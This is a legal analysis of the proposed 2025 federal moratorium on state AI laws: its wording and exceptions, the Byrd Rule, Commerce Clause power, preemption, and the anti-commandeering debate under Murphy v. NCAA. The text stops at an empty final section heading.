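# The constitutional debate over the Guthrie moratorium on state AI laws

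## What the moratorium said and which constitutional rules apply

The Guthrie moratorium was a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate artificial intelligence. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released it on May 11, 2025, as one subsection of H.R. 1, a large tax and spending bill titled the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Reason (2025) counted 635 state AI bills in 2024, of which nearly 100 became law, and about 1,000 more in the first half of 2025. Supporters of the ban wanted to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. Opponents, who included both Republican and Democratic state officials, feared that it would remove protections that Congress had not replaced. The dispute also raises the constitutional question of whether Congress may stop states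 from enforcing their own laws on a subject that it has mostly left unregulated.

Guthrie's committee approved the text on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, and the full House passed H.R. 1 on May 22 by 215 to 214. On June 5 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a rewrite that made the ban a condition on federal broadband money. At 4:24 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the moratorium, according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4. Because the moratorium never became law, no court ruled on it.

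### The House text

Section 43201 of the bill, in the version Congress published after House passage, first provides $500 million for the Department of Commerce to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) then bars states and their political subdivisions, for ten years after the bill's enactment, from enforcing any of their laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

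The ban applies to states and their political subdivisions, such as cities and counties. Federal agencies could still apply federal law to AI. The sentence refers to private companies only by implication, as the parties against whom a state would otherwise have enforced its AI laws.

The bill did not define "enforce." On its face, the word lets legislatures pass AI laws during the ten years and keep existing ones, as long as nobody puts them into effect. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes the provision as cutting off even the possibility of new state frameworks. That fairly describes the practical result, but the text did not forbid states to enact laws. It is less clear whether the moratorium covered private lawsuits. If a rejected job applicant sues an employer under a state AI statute, the state is not a party, but a state court would be giving effect to state law.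 The exceptions list "civil liability" among the burdens that a surviving law may not place on AI, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover such suits, although they did not say so in the operative sentence.

The definitions are broad. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that operates even partly by using AI. An automated decision system need not involve AI. A process built on ordinary statistics or data analytics qualifies if it produces a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision, so some credit scores would fit. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from the liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, interprets the ban as covering local limits on AI data centers. The word "hardware" gives that interpretation some support, although a zoning rule about a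 building is very different from a rule about the machines inside it.

### Which laws escape

The exceptions protect laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to make it easier to adopt by streamlining procedures such as licensing and zoning. A law that opened public roads to AI test vehicles would be an example. The bill also exempts laws that impose no substantive requirements on AI, such as design, documentation or liability rules, except requirements that federal law also imposes or that a generally applicable law imposes in the same manner on non-AI systems with comparable functions. Fees and bonds must be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and comparable systems. A state may also enforce any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty."

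How many state laws the exceptions save depends on whether a law must meet one of them or all of them. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, treat each exception as sufficient by itself, so that a general statute against deceptive business practices would still apply to an AI company. (Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, had proposed a moratorium in 2024.) But the drafters joined the clauses on easing deployment, on substantive requirements and on fees with "and." Read literally, the text requires a law to satisfy all of them, and a consumer-fraud statute fails the first because it was not passed to ease the deployment of AI. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, doubts that generally applicable laws were exempt under either the committee's text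 or the House's.

There are decent arguments against the literal reading. It would give the words about generally applicable laws almost no effect, since few laws written to speed up AI also impose general requirements on it. A court might also decide that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exception. Frazier and Thierer point here to the presumption against preemption, under which courts hesitate to displace traditional state powers unless Congress has clearly intended that, though they add that its use with explicit preemption clauses is disputed. On balance the supporters' reading looks more likely to have won, but relying on state law would still have been risky. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup (2025) that one could reasonably read an exception as saving state privacy laws, but that nobody could count on courts to agree.

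Even on the generous reading, the moratorium could have blocked AI-specific parts of general laws. Frazier and Thierer give the example of a state that amends its privacy law to demand impact assessments only from companies using AI models. The moratorium would leave the general law in force but might block the amendment. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise expected the moratorium to put at risk states' rules on automated decisions but not the rest of their privacy statutes. It was unsure about Illinois's law on biometric data.

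The criminal-penalty exception narrows the moratorium, perhaps more than its drafters intended. It applies to each provision separately, regardless of the provision's purpose. A legislature could apparently have preserved an AI rule by making its violation a misdemeanor, although the phrase "to the extent" leaves room to argue that only the criminal sanction would survive, not civil fines for the same conduct.

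### The committee's wording and the House's

Much of the commentary quotes an earlier draft. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) contains the wording Guthrie released, which differs from the House text in several places.

| | Committee wording | House text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State laws covered | Those "regulating" AI | Those "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI |
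| Link to commerce | None | AI "entered into interstate commerce" |
| Source of the law | Any law or regulation | Laws of the state or its subdivisions |
| Laws easing AI adoption | "And" joins removing obstacles to streamlining procedures | "Or" joins them |
| Criminal penalties | No exception | Exception |
| Definition of "AI system" | Includes "software" and "application" | Omits both words |

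A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material and preserving criminal penalties. The moratorium's limit to a state's own laws was added last, through an amendment contained in the House Committee on Rules' *House Report 119-113* (2025), which is dated the day before the vote. This limit was probably meant to leave states free to enforce federal law, since some federal statutes authorize state attorneys general to sue.

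Some publications kept quoting the committee's wording after it was revised. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reports the House vote but quotes the committee's sentence, and Hung's article quotes the same sentence a year later. The difference is small for a news story, but it matters for a constitutional argument because the committee's sentence lacks the interstate-commerce phrase, which bears directly on whether Congress had the power to act.

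### The Byrd Rule is a separate question

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so a separate moratorium bill would have needed votes from at least seven Democrats. Reconciliation, a procedure that Congress created in 1974 for budget legislation, limits debate and lets a bill pass by simple majority. But the Byrd Rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, bars provisions extraneous to the budget from such bills. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that change must not be "merely incidental" to the provision's non-budgetary purpose. Any senator may object on the floor to a provision that fails this test, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the rules, usually reviews the bill beforehand.

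Weil, who teaches law at Touro, argued on May 30 that the House text plainly broke this rule. State AI laws might affect what federal agencies pay for AI products, but he considered any such effect remote and incidental to the ban's real purpose. The rule allows a provision with no budget effect if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has such an effect. Weil did not find it credible that Commerce needed every state to stop enforcing AI laws for a decade in order to spend $500 million on its own computers.

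He also had two precedents from 2021. The parliamentarian advised against including a higher minimum wage, even though the Congressional Budget Office projected substantial effects on federal wages, benefit programs and tax receipts. She also advised against including legal status for some undocumented immigrants, judging that the policy change outweighed its budget effects. Both measures affected the budget far more directly than the moratorium did, and the Democratic majority accepted her advice both times.

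Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the moratorium at the committee's markup, saying it was needed to "safeguard" the $500 million (Inside Global Tech, 2025). In *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, Hendrix (2025) quotes the IAPP's Cobun Zweifel-Keegan on the apparent logic, which is that the government cannot modernize efficiently if differing state laws slow the spread of commercial AI. Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to call that contrived. Frazier and Thierer record another argument, that a uniform national market would produce growth and therefore tax revenue. But almost any economic regulation affects growth, and the minimum wage failed even though official estimates showed it would affect the budget. Weil had the stronger argument on the House text. The parliamentarian's favorable decision on June 21 did not settle the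 point, because it concerned Cruz's version, which was linked to broadband money.

These procedural rules do not affect whether Congress has the power to enact a moratorium. A provision that violates the Byrd Rule stays in the bill and can become law if no senator objects, and 60 senators can vote to waive the rule. The House waived all points of order against H.R. 1, including one against costly unfunded mandates on state governments. Neither chamber can waive a constitutional limit, even unanimously. Weil's article makes a procedural argument and does not claim that the moratorium exceeded Congress's constitutional power.

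### Federal power and preemption

Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, called enumerated powers. The main one at issue in the House text is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which comes from the Commerce Clause. Cruz's version drew on the power to spend money and attach conditions to it. States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect health, safety and welfare, and they don't need a grant from the federal Constitution to use it. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. The Supreme Court interprets this division of authority to bar Congress from commandeering states, which means ordering them to make, enforce or refrain from making law.

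Where both Congress and the states may legislate, the Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes valid federal law prevail over state law. This is called preemption, and courts recognize express, field and conflict forms of it.

Express preemption rests on a clause in a federal statute that identifies the state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Courts infer field preemption, without such a clause, when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room to regulate. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court found that Congress had occupied the field of registering foreign nationals, and it struck down Arizona's own penalty for breaking the federal registration rules. Conflict preemption applies when a person cannot obey both laws, or when the state law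 obstructs Congress's purpose. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court held that federal law preempted a New Hampshire law that in effect required a generic drug maker to strengthen a warning label that federal law forbade it to change.

Frazier and Thierer classify the moratorium as express preemption, which fits its wording. Hung objects that the Supremacy Clause displaces only *conflicting* state law, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state AI laws even if they conflicted with no federal law. By itself the objection goes too far, because an express preemption clause creates the conflict. The airline act, for example, preempts a state cap on air fares even if no federal fare rule contradicts it. Hung's stronger point is that the moratorium offered no federal oversight in exchange.

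To be valid, a preemption clause must meet two requirements from *Murphy v National Collegiate Athletic Association*, a 2018 U.S. Supreme Court decision about a federal law that kept states from authorizing sports betting. First, the clause must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The Supremacy Clause is not such a power, because it only ranks laws whose authority comes from elsewhere. Second, the clause must be best read as regulating private actors, because the Constitution empowers Congress to regulate individuals, not states. The second requirement was an obvious problem for the moratorium, which was written as a sentence beginning "no State." While the bill was still before Guthrie's committee, Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy that he saw a tension between the moratorium and *Murphy*.

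## Whether the commerce power reaches state AI laws

Congress almost certainly has the power to regulate most of the AI that the House text covers, so the moratorium would probably have met *Murphy*'s first requirement. The doubts concern state laws on political speech and on the state's own agencies, but even there a court might have avoided the constitutional question by reading the text narrowly.

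### How far the power extends

The Supreme Court allows Congress to regulate the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and telephone networks, and the people, goods and equipment that move through them. Congress may also regulate activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. Most disputes are about this last power, because purely local activity can affect a national market.

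In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), an Ohio farmer had grown more wheat than his federal quota allowed and planned to use much of it on his own farm. The Court reasoned that Congress could regulate even his trivial surplus because, if many farmers did the same, they would buy less wheat and the national price would fall. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied this reasoning to two Californians who used locally grown marijuana as medicine, which state law allowed. Congress had banned the national market in the drug and could rationally expect some home-grown marijuana to enter it, so the Court did not require proof that theirs had.

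In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court limited the commerce power by striking down a federal ban on guns near schools. The government argued that gun violence raises insurance costs and harms education, which makes workers less productive. The Court rejected this argument because it would let Congress regulate almost anything. Having a gun near a school is not an economic activity, and the statute did not require any link between the particular gun and interstate commerce. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence, even though Congress had gathered extensive evidence of economic harm. The Court refused to add up the economic effects of crimes that were not themselves economic.

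Commercial AI is much closer to the wheat in Wickard v. Filburn and the marijuana in Gonzales v. Raich than to the handgun in United States v. Lopez. A company in California may charge a customer in Ohio for a chatbot that runs on servers in Virginia. That sale is plainly interstate commerce, so Congress can regulate it without having to show that such sales affect interstate commerce in the aggregate.

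In *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, an article for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, Stout (2025) argues for federal power along these lines. He cites no court decisions, but his facts fit the doctrine. Developers train large models on data from across the country, cloud services may process a request in several states, and even systems that run locally often depend on models or updates from elsewhere. He cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, which is little evidence of what AI laws cost. But a court wouldn't need a precise number, because it asks only whether Congress had a rational basis for finding a substantial effect on interstate commerce.

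Stout's historical precedent is weaker. In 2004 Congress restricted the Federal Aviation Administration from making new safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft, but Congress can limit a federal agency's powers without raising any question about the states. Thierer (2025), testifying to a House Judiciary subcommittee after the moratorium had failed, had better examples in Congress's preemption of state laws on airlines, railroad safety and medical devices. He argued that the founders gave Congress the commerce power to remove barriers between the states, and that if Congress did not act, California and New York would in effect set AI policy for everyone.

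The moratorium was far broader than those statutes. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act. An airline law modeled on the moratorium would have displaced any state law regulating airplanes in interstate commerce. That breadth is a good reason to doubt the policy, but the Commerce Clause does not confine Congress to narrow subjects.

Some of the moratorium's opponents accept that the commerce power reaches AI. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, writes that Congress "clearly has the power to regulate AI" under the Commerce Clause, yet he calls the moratorium "almost certainly" an unconstitutional command to the states. His constitutional objection is to how Congress used the power, which is the subject of *Murphy*'s second requirement.

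### What "entered into interstate commerce" adds

Lawyers call a phrase like this a jurisdictional element. It limits a federal statute to cases with some connection to interstate commerce, which a court can check in each case. After *Lopez*, Congress reenacted the school gun ban but limited it to guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce, and federal appeals courts upheld the new version.

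The committee's wording lacked the phrase but would probably still have survived a challenge to Congress's commerce power. The drug statute in *Raich* had no such element either, and the Court refused to exempt local users one by one. The phrase made the House text safer by removing the cases in which a challenger could most plausibly invoke *Lopez*.

The phrase "entered into" interstate commerce may also have narrowed the moratorium. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court explained that "affecting commerce" signals Congress's intent to use its full commerce power, while words such as "in commerce" usually cover less. Suppose a university builds a model on its own computers and never lets anyone outside the state use it. Congress could probably regulate that model under *Raich*, but it is hard to say that the model has "entered into" interstate commerce. The state could then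 have kept enforcing its AI law against the university, but not against a company that sells its model nationally.

Few AI systems would have escaped the moratorium by staying out of interstate commerce. Hung discusses a Portland, Oregon, ordinance that restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. A Portland shop is a local business, but any software it buys from a vendor in another state has entered interstate commerce. The bill did not resolve the harder case of a system built locally from downloaded open-source parts.

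### The presumption against preemption

When a statute leaves this kind of doubt, a court may presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this presumption to an express preemption clause in the federal cigarette-labeling law and let smokers sue under Maine's deceptive-practices law over the marketing of "light" cigarettes.

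In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court instead held that when a statute has an express preemption clause, judges should look to its plain wording and not apply any presumption against preemption. Puerto Rico had passed its own law for restructuring its public utilities' debts, but the federal bankruptcy code expressly barred states from imposing such plans on creditors who did not consent. The Court therefore held the Puerto Rican law invalid.

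Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how far *Franklin* goes. The Third Circuit, for example, kept the presumption in 2018 for claims over injuries from medical devices. Even where courts still apply it, Rubenstein doubts it would fit AI neatly. Protecting residents' safety is a traditional state function, but a state's rules for the most powerful models also affect national interests. Because the House text was an express clause, its defenders would have relied on *Franklin*, and states could not have counted on the presumption to save their laws.

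### Three hard cases

The commerce power clearly reaches a state law that requires companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Such a law regulates a commercial service, and a company that offers its chatbot nationally has put it into interstate commerce. Even if a bakery runs a chatbot only for customers in its own town, *Wickard* and *Raich* let Congress consider the combined effect of all such businesses on interstate commerce. The disclosure duty also applies directly to an AI system, so it falls within the operative words of the House text.

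A related California law requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that the company had relied on generalizations and hypotheticals. But winning the suit would not protect California's law from a federal statute, since Congress can preempt otherwise valid state laws.

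A state ban on election deepfakes may apply to a volunteer who shares a fake video of a candidate for governor and sells nothing. Such political speech is not economic activity, so *Lopez* and *Morrison* make it difficult for Congress to rely on aggregate effects. If the volunteer posts the video online, however, Congress can rely on its power over the channels of interstate commerce, which include the internet. For congressional races, the Elections Clause also lets Congress override state rules on how elections are run. Congress's power is least certain over a leaflet that a volunteer hands out during a state race.

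The House text may not have covered such a ban at all. It displaced laws regulating AI models and systems, and a fake video is neither. A rule against publishing deceptive images regulates the speaker, while a rule requiring image generators to refuse requests for fake candidates regulates the AI system. The second rule fits both the text and the commerce power much better. Deepfake laws may also fail for reasons unrelated to Congress. A federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its law on AI-generated images against a former state lawmaker and his political action committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*).

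**A state's rules for its own agencies.** A state might require an official to review each case before its welfare office cuts benefits on a computer's recommendation. The office probably bought the software in a national market, and the commerce power can extend to state agencies. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Supreme Court let Congress apply federal wage rules to a city's transit system. But a federal ban on the state's rule would interfere with how the state governs itself, and courts require much clearer language before they read a statute to impose such a ban.

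That requirement comes from *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991). Missouri's constitution made judges retire at 70, and several judges sued under the federal law against age discrimination. The law applied to state employees but exempted policymaking appointees, and it was unclear whether judges were among them. The Court held that Congress must make its intention "unmistakably clear" before a federal statute overrides a state's choices about its own government. Because this statute was ambiguous, Missouri could keep its retirement age.

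In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Court applied the same rule to an express preemption clause. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars states from prohibiting "any entity" from offering telecommunications service. Missouri had barred its cities from offering it, and the cities argued that they were entities under the Act. The Court held that the phrase was not clear enough to limit a state's power over its own subdivisions. Thierer cites this clause as an example of Congress's leadership on technology, but the case shows that a court can read even broad wording narrowly when it affects a state's internal affairs.

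The House text had a similar weakness. It plainly applied to states, but only when they "enforce" laws. A governor who tells an agency how to use its software is not enforcing a law in the usual sense, so a court would probably not have applied the text to these internal rules. *Gregory* is only a rule of interpretation, however, so a future Congress could cover state agencies explicitly. The courts would then have to decide whether the Tenth Amendment allowed it.

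### State laws that courts would uphold

Supporters of the moratorium often add that many state AI laws are already unconstitutional under the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit that courts place on state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily. This claim is separate from the claim that Congress can impose the moratorium, and much weaker. Some supporters also use it to argue that the moratorium needed no federal standard. Farlow, a Vanderbilt law student, makes both claims in his post *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*. He calls Congress's power to impose the moratorium clear, and warns that a patchwork of state laws could halt AI development, a burden he thinks courts would almost certainly find excessive.

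Farlow relies on *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the Supreme Court said that a state may not regulate commerce taking place wholly outside its borders. His argument is much harder to defend after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which he does not discuss. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was, and most of the cost fell on producers in other states. The Court held that such effects outside the state do not by themselves make a law unconstitutional.

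Some of the doctrine survived *Ross*. States still may not favor their own businesses over outsiders. Courts can still strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), although the justices disagreed about how to apply it. Some direct regulation of out-of-state transactions also remains forbidden. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group American Innovators Network, cites a 2025 decision in which the Eighth Circuit ruled against Minnesota's attempt to control the prices drug makers charged wholesalers outside the state. An AI law might fail similarly if it set prices for sales in other states, but ordinary safety and disclosure rules don't do that.

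The burden argument also depends on whether companies can adapt their products to each state. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that they now can, unlike the website operators of the 1990s, who often could not tell where their users were. xAI supplied some evidence for this when it challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. It told the court it would suspend features for users in that state, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The burden argument is more plausible for rules about training, which are harder to localize because a developer would not normally train a separate model for each state.

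No ruling in 2026 appears to have settled the question. xAI included a dormant Commerce Clause claim in its April suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026)). The Justice Department joined the case but argued equal protection instead. A magistrate judge paused enforcement after both sides and the department asked to suspend the deadlines, so the order did not decide whether the law was valid (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). By July Colorado had repealed the law. In September, a judge let Minnesota keep enforcing its AI nudification law because xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, but he did not decide the company's free-speech claim (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026)).

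Congress does not have to wait for these cases, because it may displace state laws that courts would uphold. It could have preempted California's pork law even after the Court upheld it in *Ross*. The dormant Commerce Clause applies when Congress has not legislated, and judges use it cautiously because they are poorly placed to weigh one state's interests against the national economy's. The pork producers had repeatedly asked Congress for a uniform national rule before they sued, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that Congress was better equipped than the courts to make that choice.

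## Whether the House text regulated private parties or commanded the states

Under *Murphy*'s second requirement, Congress can displace valid state laws only by regulating private parties. The House text addressed only states, so critics called it commandeering. A court would probably still have upheld it by reading it to give AI companies a federal right not to face certain state laws. This prediction is much less certain than the one about the commerce power, because the text never mentions such a right.

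### From radioactive waste to sports betting

The rule against commandeering dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. United States* (1992). In 1985, with 31 states short of places to send low-level radioactive waste, Congress adopted a plan based on one from the National Governors' Association. A state that missed the last deadline had to either take ownership of the waste produced within its borders or regulate disposal as Congress directed. The Court held that Congress could impose neither duty, so it could not make states choose between them. New York officials had supported the law, but the Court considered their consent irrelevant because the division of power between the federal and state governments exists to protect individuals.

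One remark in the opinion helps the moratorium's supporters. The justices objected to Congress forcing states to regulate waste disposal, but they thought Congress could preempt all state regulation of it if it wished. They did not have to decide whether Congress could preempt state regulation without putting anything in its place.

In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to police officers. Congress had ordered state and local police to run background checks on people buying handguns, and the Court held that Congress could not conscript even officials who do routine work. *Printz* is relevant because the House text restricted enforcement, so it would mostly have bound agency staff and prosecutors, not legislators.

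Both of those laws required states to act. The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 barred states from "authorizing" sports betting, with exemptions for the few that already allowed it. Congress did not make sports betting a federal crime. In 2014 New Jersey repealed its own ban for casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued. The U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Murphy* that such a repeal was an authorization, and that the law therefore forced New Jersey to keep a ban it no longer wanted. The leagues had argued that Congress commandeers a state only when it orders the state to act. The Court called this distinction "empty" and struck the law down.

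### Why the airline law is different

The leagues also defended the betting law as ordinary preemption. The Court answered that every form of preemption rests on a federal law that restricts private parties or gives them rights, and that this provision did neither. Someone who opened a betting shop would not have violated the provision and could not have invoked it against a state that prohibited betting.

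The Court's main contrasting example was the Airline Deregulation Act, whose preemption clause also looks like an order because it provides that "no State" shall "enact or enforce" the laws it displaces. But the Court reasoned that, in substance, the clause gives airlines a federal right to engage in certain conduct "subject only to certain (federal) constraints." A moratorium is therefore not invalid merely because it begins with "no State."

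The airline clause differs from the House text in two ways. It names the companies it protects, while the House text names only AI models and systems. Federal officials also kept some control over airlines. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Court held that states could not use their consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, but the federal Department of Transportation could still act against them.

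The House text did not qualify for another exception to the commandeering rule, which covers laws that treat states and private parties alike. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), for example, the Court upheld federal limits on how both states and private companies disclose personal information from driver's license records. The moratorium restricted states only in their role as regulators, a role that private companies don't have.

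### Rubenstein's argument and Riggs's replies

David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, argued against the House text in Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025), a week after the House vote, and then in his law review article. He notes that the text places no duty on companies that develop or use AI and gives them no express right. He also argues that no other federal framework governs AI in private markets, whereas the airline clause was part of a comprehensive federal scheme. He concludes that the text only commands the states, as the law in *Murphy* did. He adds that the rule against commanding states is categorical, so courts may not weigh it against a national interest such as competition with China.

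*Moratoria After Murphy*, an article by Yale law student Riggs for the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, disputes each step. Riggs thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea but within Congress's power.

Riggs answers the point about wording by saying that the right can be implicit, as it is in the airline act, and need not be a right to do anything in particular. Airlines may generally set fares without state interference, but a state could probably still punish an airline for charging passengers of different races different fares. They have a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law. Riggs compares this to the First Amendment's protection of religious exercise, which does not excuse a Catholic who speeds to get to Mass but does protect her from laws that single out religion.

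*Murphy* supports this idea better than Riggs's analogy does. In discussing the Arizona immigration case, the Court described the federal registration rules as giving foreign nationals a right "to be free from any other registration requirements," which is a right against a category of state laws. Rubenstein could fairly respond that those foreign nationals already had federal registration duties, while the House text would have freed AI companies from state rules without giving them federal ones.

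Riggs replies that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because it lacked an accompanying federal standard. He suspects that the supposed requirement comes from field preemption, where the extent of federal regulation matters only because there is no express clause. He also cites the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a system to regulate them. But Congress stated that right explicitly, and Rubenstein accepts that an explicit right to engage in an activity would be enough.

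Riggs also argues that if the dormant Commerce Clause can invalidate state laws without a federal statute, Congress can surely invalidate them by passing one. The comparison shows that a state law can be invalidated without a federal standard to replace it, but it's weaker as a defense of the moratorium, because courts strike down a law under that doctrine only after finding something wrong with it, whereas the House text would have displaced harmless AI laws too.

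Riggs is more persuasive when he imagines a valid drug-labeling statute that preempts state labeling rules. He argues that if Congress later repealed the federal labeling duties but kept the preemption clause, the repeal could not turn that clause into a command to the states. Congress did something close to this when it deregulated the airlines, lifting federal controls and barring the states from replacing them with their own.

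### Whether the right is only a by-product

Rubenstein responds that the federal right must be more than an incidental consequence of a ban on state action. Otherwise, Congress could turn any command to the states into preemption by pointing to whoever benefits. On this view, the House text would have given AI companies only the incidental benefit of states not enforcing their AI laws, not a federal right.

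The objection does not quite succeed, because the sports betting law cannot be rewritten as a right for the people state law regulates. It kept New Jersey's restrictions on casinos in place, whereas the moratorium would have removed restrictions from companies, as preemption usually does. Under Riggs's reading, Congress therefore still could not order states to regulate or stop them from repealing their own restrictions.

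It would also leave the commandeering rule with little effect when Congress simply wants states to stop regulating business. One passage in *Murphy* suggests that the Court wanted the rule to limit Congress more than that. The Court noted that its earlier decisions had never upheld a law directing states "to refrain from enacting a regulation" of activities within their borders. Taken literally, that describes a ban on state AI laws fairly well, but it also describes the airline act, which the Court approved a few paragraphs later.

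The Court's reasons for the commandeering rule give Rubenstein mixed support. One is that Congress should not shift the cost of regulation to the states, but a moratorium on enforcement would have cost them little or nothing. Another is that voters should know whom to blame, but officials who stopped enforcing a state chatbot law could have pointed to a federal statute that plainly required them to stop. The remaining reason, that divided power protects individual liberty, helps Rubenstein more, because the House text would have kept the states from acting when the federal government had mostly chosen not to.

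Under *Murphy*, courts ask how a provision is "best read," and the House text offers some evidence of a private right. Its exceptions refer to design, documentation and liability requirements, which states impose mainly on companies. Courts also prefer a reasonable reading that makes a statute constitutional to one that makes it invalid. The sports leagues invoked that principle in *Murphy* and lost because the Court found the betting law unconstitutional on either reading, but here the private-right reading would save the statute. Riggs's view is therefore more likely to prevail, though a court that wanted Congress to state the right explicitly could reasonably side with Rubenstein.

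Riggs's article describes a moratorium as a freeze on *new* state laws, but the House text barred enforcement of old and new laws alike. The House text therefore avoids a problem that worries him. If California banned students from using AI to write essays before a freeze and Montana tried to do so after it began, Californians would face a ban that Montanans did not, which would make it hard to identify a right that all Americans share. The House text also let legislatures keep passing AI laws, so it was further from dictating how legislators vote than the betting law was.

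### A Utah chatbot company's defense

A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and it lets the state fine suppliers up to $2,500 per violation. If the moratorium had become law and Utah had fined a company whose chatbot did not make the disclosure, the company would have argued that federal law barred Utah from enforcing the requirement. The moratorium's exceptions would probably not have allowed the fine, because the duty applies specifically to AI and the penalty is not criminal.

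On Riggs's reading, the company has a federal right to be free of Utah's chatbot law for ten years, so it does not have to pay. It still may not deceive its users. If it advertised the chatbot as a licensed human therapist, Utah could probably sue under its general consumer-fraud law, at least if courts read the exceptions generously. The Federal Trade Commission could also act under the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Like an airline, the company would be free of one kind of state law but still subject to federal constraints.

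Rubenstein would argue that no federal law lets the company offer a chatbot without the disclosure. The company benefits from an order that Congress gave to Utah, but Congress had no power to give that order, so Utah may collect the fine.

If the moratorium is valid, the Utah company has a defense that would defeat the fine. A New Jersey casino that took bets before the state repealed its ban would have had no such defense against state prosecutors under the sports betting law, which existed to keep the state's prohibition in force. This practical difference is a strong reason to treat the House text as preemption, although Rubenstein would say that this argument assumes the disputed order is valid.

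### The moratorium on internet taxes

Congress enacted a similar moratorium in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which provided that no state or political subdivision could tax internet access, or impose multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce, for three years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The act did not create a federal tax on internet access to replace the state taxes.

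The act is a problem for Rubenstein's argument, since it also addresses states, contains no explicit private right and has no matching federal standard. Riggs's reading easily explains the act, under which internet providers and their customers have a federal right not to pay certain state taxes. The original act let some states keep access taxes they already enforced, so it treated people in different states differently, as Riggs's freeze on new laws would have done.

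Rubenstein could respond that the tax ban is much narrower and that its beneficiaries are obvious. Both distinctions are sensible, but, as he emphasizes, commandeering does not depend on how much a law intrudes. A better response is that the tax act may be vulnerable too. The Illinois Supreme Court applied it in 2013 to strike down a law that made some online retailers collect sales tax, but that was five years before *Murphy*. The act's long use doesn't guarantee its validity either, since the sports betting law lasted 26 years before the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down. The tax act therefore shows that Congress has long assumed it has this power, which is useful evidence but not a holding that it does.

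### What the state attorneys general argued

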